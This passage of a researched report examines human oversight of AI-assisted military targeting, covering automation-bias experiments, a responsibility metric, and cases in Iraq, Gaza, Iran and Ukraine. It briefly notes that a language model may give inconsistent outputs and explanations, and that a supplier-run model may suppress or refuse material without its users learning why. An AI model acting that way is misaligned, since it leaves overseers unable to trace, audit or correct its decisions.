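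Even with the right version, investigators may not be able to replay a decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different outputs, and different explanations, for identical inputs. The log must therefore contain the original output. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the armed forces may also be unable to find out why the model suppressed or refused something.

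A log can show that an officer had a file open for 40 seconds and clicked "approve", but not what the officer was thinking or whether they read past the first line.

### Whether readable models perform worse

For data in tables, readable models are frequently only slightly less accurate than opaque ones, though developers often justify opaque models by their greater accuracy. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites older work in which simple models often had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biomedical and pharmaceutical tasks that found a limited loss of accuracy, and another in public policy that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and readability.

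*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* found that a readable model performed slightly worse than an opaque one. Given one positive and one negative case at random, the readable model ranked them correctly 90.0 per cent of the time, compared with 91.7 per cent for the opaque model. The paper still leans towards opaque models because, on its datasets, explanations added afterwards could show almost as much as the readable model would have. That conclusion is reasonable for average cases, but it doesn't rule out the worst cases that Bilodeau and colleagues identified.

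The evidence is less favourable for images, sound and language. *Transparent AI* (2025) predicts a larger gap where a model has to find subtle patterns in a great many inputs, as it does in much of the work of finding targets. Researchers have made small language models easier to interpret by forcing most of their internal connections to zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the parts of the network responsible for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. But making a model of a given size sparser makes it less capable, and Barez and colleagues consider it impractical at present to build sparse models large enough to match today's leading ones.

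So the trade-off is probably minor for software that weighs reports but serious for software that recognises objects in video. A military could use an opaque network to find the launch rail and a readable model to combine that finding with the radar report. The operator would still have to rely on the network to find the rail, but could check its finding against the video.

If people review a model's output, models should be compared by the errors that remain after review, not by the accuracy of the software alone. Suppose an opaque model makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases and reviewers catch 5, while a readable one makes 50 and reviewers catch 20. The opaque model then leaves 35 errors and the readable one 30. Engineers can't determine whether reviewers catch more errors when they can read the model just by comparing models, because that depends on how people respond to explanations.

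### Who can use what

| Person | Time available | Most useful tools | What they still won't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Minutes | Readable score with the source and date of each input; confidence calibrated for the present setting | Whether the inputs are true |
| Commander | Hours | Test results for similar conditions; reruns without the doubtful evidence | The error rate in conditions nobody tested |
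| Reviewer | Months | Full test records; readable models; attributions as a source of leads, followed by repeated queries | What the enemy will do later |
| Investigator | Afterwards | Logs and a preserved copy of the software | What the officer considered before approving |

A tool that works for a reviewer may be useless to an operator. A reviewer can spend a week finding out that a network recognises launchers partly by the colour of the sand around them. An operator needs that finding in a few words, such as "Unreliable outside desert".

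Some gaps would remain even if a state disclosed everything, including the code, the training data and every test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. Publishing a network's billions of internal numbers wouldn't close this gap, because the developers already have those numbers and still don't fully understand the network.

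Disclosure also cannot supply facts that nobody collected. If no sensor covered the inside of a building, even a fully transparent system has no information about who is there. If software permits up to ten civilian deaths for destroying a radar, its makers can publish that limit and explain how they applied it, but someone still has to decide whether ten deaths would be excessive.

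## What operators do with machine recommendations

An operator can err by accepting a machine's bad advice or by rejecting its good advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recount in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 worked under an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

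The Patriot case is an example of automation bias, in which people either act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it would do better than their own judgement.

### Two experiments from 2024

For a 2024 journal article, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each as friendly or hostile by its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the participant could change theirs. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

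People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. They suggest that novices distrust AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and the best informed have learned when to question it.

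However, these figures count changed answers, which can include wrong answers corrected on good advice. In the practice rounds, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to their first answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who is open to influence than about who is misled.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) made the stakes more vivid by reminding participants, who played drone operators, that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian, for 0.65 seconds apiece. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot said whether it agreed, and the participant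 answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot said that it could be wrong, but in fact it agreed or disagreed at random.

In the laboratory, 135 participants reversed their identification of a target in 58.3 per cent of cases when a robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent before they heard the robot to 53.8 per cent after it disagreed. In a second experiment, 423 people online reversed theirs in 67.3 per cent of cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. A talking humanoid persuaded people only slightly more often than a machine that displayed its answer in a text box (67.9 against 65.1 per cent), which is relevant because targeting software looks much more like the text box. People were also less willing to reverse an initial identification of a target as civilian than as an enemy.

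Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but the participants could hardly have known that the advice was worthless. They were unsure of their own answers, and nobody told them how often the robot was right. The robot disagreed with the laboratory group in half of the trials. A perfect robot would have disagreed in about 28 per cent, and that difference is hard to notice in 12 trials. So the experiments show that people defer to an adviser of unknown reliability, not that they ignore evidence against it. An officer who has only a manufacturer's assurance is in a similar position.

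### Studies of military participants

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis of errors used the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of cases and the public in 9.0 per cent. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, and the results are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to and background in AI, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this made hardly any difference to the public.

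This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that military training caused the difference. The public sample answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and people who choose West Point may differ from other students before they arrive.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of cases, about as often as the public, and conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias. The figure is probably too high. The researchers say they looked at cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, so they received advice in about 519 easier rounds. The paper's count of 516 cases is close to that total, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a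 correct first answer. A cadet who kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice.

Advice can also change how people weigh lives. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with a robot or a human assistant in a simulated command centre. They then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, from saving all the civilians to saving all the soldiers. When the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 changed their answer. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. No comparison group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have reconsidered on their own. The advice contained no new facts, however. Commanders make a similar kind of judgement when they decide whether civilian deaths would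 be excessive.

Cadets were about as likely to change their answer after the first advice from a robot (20 of 41) as from a human (10 of 21). West Point cadets in the aircraft task also responded about equally to AI and human advice. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a colleague, which would be no less dangerous.

The participants closest to a working crew were 36 active-duty personnel trained to find threats on the seabed in sonar images. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, kept them awake for more than 24 hours and gave them software that highlighted likely objects but missed some threats and marked some harmless things. As they tired, their accuracy with the software held steady, but their confidence became a worse guide to whether they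 were right, and they trusted the software less. In real missions, the navy uses confidence ratings to help decide what to send to confirm or destroy a suspected threat. Participants were alert during the only session without the software, so the study can't show how well tired operators would have done unaided.

### Time pressure, workload and experience

Time pressure probably makes people more likely to accept advice by making them less sure of their own judgment. In Holbrook and colleagues' laboratory experiment, people who deferred to the robot had rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their own answer. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the effect of time alone is unclear.

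A heavy workload can lead reviewers to approve files unchecked, but it can also lead them to ignore the software. Smith and colleagues describe earlier research on this "cry wolf" effect. In a simulated drone task, people responded more slowly and less accurately to alerts when many were false. Obvious mistakes are particularly damaging. In another experiment, people lost trust in an aid that made errors on easy targets, even though it was perfect on difficult ones. If 85 per cent of the people on the software's list were not fighters, as in the earlier illustration, conscientious reviewers would reject most of the list and might eventually dismiss a correct warning too.

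As software becomes more accurate, reviewers may become less likely to catch the errors that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A unit that has approved 500 valid targets in a row may therefore be less likely to notice that the next one is a school.

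Experience with the task seems to help. In the nine-country experiment, people who got every practice round right changed their answer in response to AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Evidence about experience with AI is mixed. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who had used AI before followed wrong advice in 32.3 per cent of cases, compared with 40.2 per cent for those who had not. Kahn and colleagues measured errors directly and found that background in AI made no significant difference, but they did not test for the rise and fall that Horowitz and Kahn had found.

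In the 2023 experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. In one experiment, they also carried the bias over to ambiguous cases. An armed force that withdraws a flawed program may therefore also need to retrain the people who reviewed its recommendations.

### Explanations and first judgements

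A good explanation should make people more likely to follow right advice and less likely to follow wrong advice, but much of the research measures trust instead. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that 28 of 57 studies reported more trust, confidence or willingness to adopt AI systems, and that trust tended to grow when systems gave clear explanations. More trust is useful only if the system is reliable. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 experiment with dermatologists, found that those who trusted the AI more were better at accepting its correct advice but worse at resisting its incorrect advice.

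*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* found that participants overall switched to the AI's answer in 48 per cent of cases when it was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong, a gap of 14 points. Those with prior AI experience who received written explanations switched in 51.1 and 36.9 per cent of cases, also a gap of about 14 points. On these figures, written explanations did little to help people tell good advice from bad.

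Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, warn that explanations can also increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or mentally demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs prompt people to check the advice independently. For an officer reviewing a building, the latest image and its date would probably help more than a fluent paragraph about why it is a command post.

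Another way to make people think is to have them commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues recommend testing this. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which Buçinca and colleagues reduced overtrust with "cognitive forcing functions", steps that interrupt quick acceptance of advice. But Holbrook and colleagues' own participants had already committed to an answer, and most of them still reversed it when the robot disagreed. The experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so commitment may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't prevent overtrust.

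Having reviewers make a judgment before they see the software's advice is harder in targeting, because a proposed target already reveals that advice. A unit could mix proposed targets with known civilian sites and show reviewers the evidence before the software's verdict. This would take time, but the unit would then have a record of how often reviewers were right before they saw the verdict and whether seeing it improved their decisions.

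### How much the person adds

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision. Combinations tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Explaining the AI's output made no significant difference.

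This comparison undermines the assumption that adding a human reviewer always makes decisions more accurate. The later study of dermatologists suggests one reason why: they relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but the difference was small. It doesn't follow that armed forces should remove whichever is less accurate, the person or the software. Commanders often can't know in advance which that will be for a particular target, since software that identifies tanks better than people do may be worse at identifying houses. The comparison also leaves out any moral reason for a person to decide.

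A person may also approve every strike and still have little influence on which ones happen. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure this. For software that classifies objects and a person who decides whether to attack them, the formula is:

Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*)

*Z* is whether an object is attacked and *Y* is the software's classification. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, calculated as −Σ *p* log₂ *p* over the possible outcomes. It is 0 if the outcome is certain and 1 if two outcomes are equally likely. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty about whether the object is attacked that remains once the software's classification is known. In the model, only the person can cause that uncertainty. A score of 0 means the classification fully determines the outcome, and 1 means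 the two are unrelated.

Suppose software examines 1,000 objects and proposes 200 as targets. An officer approves 196 of them, rejects four and never attacks any of the other 800. Among the proposals, the chance of an attack is 98 per cent, which gives an entropy of 0.141. Among the other 800 objects the entropy is 0, because none is attacked. Across all 1,000, the chance of an attack is 19.6 per cent, which gives an entropy of 0.714. The officer's score is:

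(0.2 × 0.141 + 0.8 × 0) / 0.714 ≈ 0.04

The officer authorised all 196 strikes but has a responsibility score of only 4 per cent. Other ways of handling the same 200 proposals give these scores:

| Officer's decisions | Strikes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 200 | 0% |
| Rejects 4 | 196 | 4% |
| Rejects 60 | 140 | 30% |
| Tosses a coin for each | About 100 | 43% |

The coin-tosser's high score shows the measure's main weakness, which is that it counts influence regardless of whether the influence was good. An officer who checked every file and found exactly four mistakes would score 4 per cent, the same as one who rejected four files at random. Low scores should prompt an investigation, but requiring a minimum score would reward arbitrary refusals.

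Douer and Meyer assume a perfectly rational person who knows how good the software is, so their results don't depend on operators being lazy. If the software is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, the person's score falls below 20 per cent, because a rational person mostly follows better advice. The score is the same whether the person must approve each attack or can only stop it, but the model ignores time, which often determines whether anyone can step in. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

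Their analysis also shows when the operator affects the outcome. In one example, the software is three times as good as the operator. The operator's score is below 10 per cent when both use a similar threshold for attacking, but rises to between 40 and 50 per cent when the operator's threshold is more than ten times higher or lower. Independent information has a similar effect. An officer with a separate drone feed, or a much stronger aversion to killing civilians than the designers had, can therefore change outcomes even when the software is better at recognising targets.

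### What laboratory tasks leave out

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real procedures for detecting threats, and they call for studies of people with relevant expertise. Their participants also had no colleagues to consult. In a real operation, analysts, a lawyer and a commander may all review a target. They might catch one another's mistakes, or each might assume that someone else has checked.

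The experiments also contained far more bad advice than an armed force would knowingly accept, and participants used the system for minutes rather than months. If consistently accurate software makes people less watchful, the experiments may understate how often trained crews would miss a rare error. But trained crews also know their task better than the participants, who were members of the public and did barely better than chance. The 58 and 67 per cent figures from the robot experiments are therefore not reliable estimates for any military unit.

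Orders also affect how much operators rely on machine recommendations. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders, not the operator's psychology. A survey can't reproduce the pressure on a junior officer whose superior expects a list of targets by evening. Automation bias could explain reports from recent wars of targets approved within seconds, but so could orders or a shortage of staff.

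### Oversight as an excuse

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies on the oversight of government software. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can promise that a person will check its software, and so adopt software it couldn't otherwise justify. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that person. Douer and Meyer use the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes such blame.

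Green wrote about civilian government, but his objection applies at least as well to targeting. An officer with 2.4 minutes per file makes the process look controlled, and may make a government more willing to use software whose error rate would be unacceptable without a reviewer.

Kahn and colleagues think their results show that training can reduce automation bias, and research on interfaces suggests that designs which encourage independent checking also help. This evidence that oversight can improve is a good answer to the claim that people can't oversee software, but a weaker one to the claim about legitimacy, because a government can promise better training and field the system before anyone knows whether the training works.

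Before an agency could use the software, Green would require it to justify that use and show that its proposed form of oversight works, and would give the public a chance to review the case. A military could get some of this evidence by planting known false targets, such as schools, among the proposals in a realistic exercise and counting how many the reviewers reject. The exercise would need many false targets, because a unit that rejected all of 20 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14 per cent, by the same reasoning as for clean weapon trials. If reviewers kept approving the planted schools, having people review the proposals would not justify fielding the software.

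## What wartime use has shown

The umpires of an exercise know which targets are schools. After a real attack, the armed force that carried it out usually holds most of the evidence, so outsiders depend heavily on what it discloses or what its members leak. It matters what caused a mistake, because different failures need different remedies:

| What failed | What would help |
|---|---|
| Users misunderstood the system | Better testing, training and displays |
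| Reviewers had too little time | Fewer targets or more staff |
| The data were wrong | Rechecking old records, connecting databases |
| Orders allowed too much harm | Stricter orders |
| Nobody decided on the target | A rule that somebody must |

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose radar and software detect and classify aircraft and missiles. In automatic mode, it fires unless the crew intervenes. On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning from a mission when a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's identification transponder, got no valid reply and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as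 a ballistic missile.

A Royal Air Force board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, identified several causes of the Tornado's loss. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, though they could have been limited to those Iraq might have used. The battery's crew had trained to recognise generic threats but not false alarms. The aircraft's transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

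The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. Those procedures suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. Almost everything in the sky was friendly, so even if the system rarely misclassified aircraft, many of its alarms would have been false.

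A person decided to shoot down the Tornado, so a rule that only required human approval would not have prevented it. The crew that fired had very little time and also didn't know that the software was prone to this kind of false alarm. The public knows this much partly because the victims belonged to an ally that could hold its own inquiry and publish the result, and civilians on the other side of a war can't count on such an inquiry.

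### Israel's target lists in Gaza

The Israeli military has acknowledged using software called the Gospel to produce targets faster. It proposes buildings as targets, while a second system, Lavender, concerns people with apparent links to Hamas and other armed groups. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes four Israeli digital tools used in Gaza, including these two, as relying on faulty data and inexact approximations.

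The most serious allegations come from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. They said Lavender had at one stage marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes one officer as saying that he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human" beyond giving a stamp of approval. According to the officers, the check was often only to confirm that the target was a man, although a sample had shown that Lavender was wrong about one person in ten. They also said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant early in the war.

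The Israeli military disputes this account. It told the Guardian that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It says that its software helps only in the early intelligence-gathering stage, and that analysts then have to examine each target independently, commanders consider the underlying sensor data and the dates of images, and legal advisers review the attack.

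Both sides may be partly right, because officers can skip checks that written procedures require. Outsiders can't settle the matter without records of how long reviews took and how many proposed targets reviewers rejected, which Israel hasn't published. They can't settle it from the scale of destruction in Gaza either, since permissive orders would have led to many deaths with or without the software.

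If the officers are right, the lack of time was largely a choice. Reviewing 37,000 names for twenty seconds each takes about 26 eight-hour shifts. At twenty minutes each, it would take about 1,540 shifts, which 50 analysts could complete in a month. Longer reviews would have cleared some of the people Lavender had wrongly marked, but wouldn't have changed the alleged allowance for civilian deaths. Even a perfect list of militants would have left their families and neighbours at risk, so stricter orders would address this alleged problem better than improved software would.

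### The school in Minab

In the war with Iran, Maven listed targets, identified the unit best placed to strike each one, and proposed munitions and directions of attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that it also combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 5,500 by 11 March, a figure that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributes to Central Command. The Decoder cites earlier press reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Pentagon hasn't said how many of those suggestions its officers rejected.

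The error behind the Minab strike was years old. By 2017, commercial satellite images showed walls between the school and the Revolutionary Guard compound, and separate entrances. Images from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database for developing targets. Staff reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody updated that database, according to officials' accounts in Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

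The most authoritative public finding comes from the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, which reported in September. According to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, ruling out a stray missile or spillover from the attack on the compound. This doesn't mean the Americans knew it was a school. The mission called the failure to identify it "beyond mere negligence" and found that the United States had acted recklessly, in passages quoted in *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026).

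The report found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply, and judges at the International Criminal Court have tended not to treat recklessness as enough for guilt. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

No published investigation has established that AI caused the strike. The UN mission cited civil society organisations that thought the most likely explanation was failures of verification, including reliance on outdated intelligence. Officials familiar with the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg in September that over-reliance on AI had contributed, but there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. In March, Albergotti's sources had blamed human analysts. These accounts are compatible, because it is also a human mistake to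 rely on software for a check without confirming that the software was doing it.

Leaked accounts differ on what warnings the staff had. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had repeatedly bypassed them for "expediency". The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated records. If CNN's sources are right, clearer displays would have helped little, and the platform should have blocked the target until somebody rechecked it. If the problem was what staff expected of Maven, training would have helped. Both accounts may be true, because the alerts and the misplaced trust could have involved different software or different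 people.

According to officials cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the order for an overwhelming opening assault also left less time to finalise targets. Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker can't excuse missing precautions by citing time pressure created by its own choice of methods. This argument applies strongly here because the United States and Israel chose when to start the war.

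Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but that such systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgements. This is plausible for a campaign that hit 1,000 targets in a day. It is less certain for this building, because people had reviewed the site in earlier years, without the pressure of that campaign, and left the wrong entry in place. Bad data is the best-supported cause, and haste and misplaced trust probably explain why nobody caught the error in February.

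The Pentagon could resolve much of this by publishing its inquiry. An official cited by Egypt Independent said that investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, and that the report had been delayed since then because they needed to examine failures going back years. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that advisers to Hegseth intended to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon would still decide when the report was complete, and the report wouldn't necessarily become public.

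### Drones that finish the attack in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a vehicle on the video screen, and software then keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few hundred metres, even if the link fails. A drone used this way isn't an autonomous weapon as defined here, because a person selected the target.

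A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. The pilot's information is therefore seconds old at impact, whereas the user of a loitering munition may have launched it hours earlier. But if the link to the drone has failed, the pilot can't call off the attack when a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

Human Rights Watch lists Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's Lancet among autonomous weapons that use AI. Saker, the Scout's Ukrainian manufacturer, told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had, on a small scale, carried out attacks without a human operator. This is a company's claim about its own product, and the wreckage of a small drone may not show whether a pilot or software chose the target.

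The evidence on performance also comes mostly from people who build or use these weapons. In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar reported that terminal guidance could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Finding targets is harder, and a Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of them because they are camouflaged. These figures suggest that people should find the targets and software should help to hit them. They don't show how often the software steers a drone into the wrong vehicle, which matters more for civilians.

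The best-documented drone attacks on civilians in the war in Ukraine were deliberate acts by human pilots, not failures of autonomy. The UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded in May 2025 that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by hunting civilians with short-range drones in Kherson province. The pilots had full technical control of the drones and could see on live video whom they were attacking. The remedy for these murders is prosecution under existing law.

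### A death nobody can trace

The United States has been relatively open about using software to find targets, but not about the software's role in particular attacks. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said machine-learning algorithms had helped to narrow down the targets, as The National (2024) reported. BNN Bloomberg called her comments the strongest known confirmation that the American military used such software to identify targets it then hit.

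A strike in Iraq that night killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car. The Pentagon later sent his brother a letter of condolence. Airwars and The Independent suggested in March 2026 that he was the first civilian killed in an AI-assisted strike whose death a military had officially acknowledged. A Central Command spokesperson told them there was "no indication that AI was used at any point" in the targeting, and then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

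The United States has acknowledged al-Rawi's death and the use of algorithms that night, but the link between them is an inference. An Airwars casualty record notes that the American report admitting civilian deaths doesn't say whether they occurred in Iraq or Syria. The letter to al-Rawi's family largely removes that doubt, but doesn't say how the military chose the target.

"No way of knowing" is in some respects a worse answer than a refusal, because a state can show secret records to an inspector it trusts, but not records that were never made. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they don't examine the technology used to choose the target. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the Maven programme, has since created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. The label could make later strikes traceable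 if it stayed with the target's file through approval and into any inquiry.

In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan goes further, asking that operators, commanders and legal advisers document their decisions throughout a system's life in a form that independent reviewers can use. In the two American cases, such records might have shown who bypassed an alert at Minab, and could at least have established whether software had proposed the target in Iraq.

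### Whether the tools spare civilians

People also misidentify targets without AI. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after hours of surveillance. Lawfare places the Minab strike alongside such earlier mistakes and argues that the problem isn't whether AI was involved. Software could prevent some of these errors by comparing old records with newer images, and at Minab a comparison with images from 2018 might have been enough. Palantir's new checks in Maven are meant to catch errors of this kind, but nobody has published how many they miss.

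According to Pentagon data reported by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software may have improved since then, and analysts who check its output may do better than either alone. These figures also don't measure errors like the one at Minab, which concerned a building's function.

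Even software that makes fewer mistakes per target can lead to more mistakes overall. Suppose a force choosing targets by hand attacks 250 and is wrong about 2 per cent of them, so it makes five mistakes. Software halves the error rate to 1 per cent, but the force now attacks 1,000 targets and makes ten mistakes. Defenders of the software could reply that a faster campaign might end the war sooner, or that the force would eventually have attacked all 1,000 targets anyway, in which case the software would have prevented ten mistakes. The right comparison depends on what the force would have done without the software.

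So far, armed forces have mostly advertised speed. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said a 20-person team using Maven had outperformed the roughly 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He also said the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If those 20 people reviewed 1,000 decisions in an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

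The same software could protect civilians better if commanders used the time it saves to check each target. If staff can assemble a file in five minutes instead of two hours, they have almost two hours to look for a newer image or send a drone. In the officials' account of the Iran campaign, most of the saved time went into attacking more targets sooner. To find out whether this is typical, researchers would need to know how many attacks used software, how long people spent on each review, and how many civilians died in attacks with and without the software. The militaries in these cases haven't published those figures, and Central Command's answer about al-Rawi suggests that some may not exist.

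## National policies, political declarations and supplier contracts

Without a treaty, the duty to keep people in control of attacks rests on governments' rules for their own forces, their promises to each other, and their contracts with software suppliers. How much each of these restrains an armed force depends on who can change or waive it and whether outsiders would find out.

### Directive 3000.09

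The best-known national rule is the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It applies to the whole department, including the military services and defence agencies. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because this requirement covers only design, a weapon can satisfy it even if nobody exercises that judgement. A separate clause requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and obey the law of war.

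The directive doesn't define "appropriate levels", and American officials have deliberately avoided the word "control". Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation in Geneva as saying that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment". Critics of Israel's alleged 20-second checks would agree. But the delegation added that automation can be a way to implement judgement. On the American view, then, decisions made when programming a weapon can count towards the human role.

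Other clauses of the directive are more concrete. Testers must try each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from the operator. Its display must show operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Internal transparency is therefore already American policy, although the word "appropriate" qualifies this clause too.

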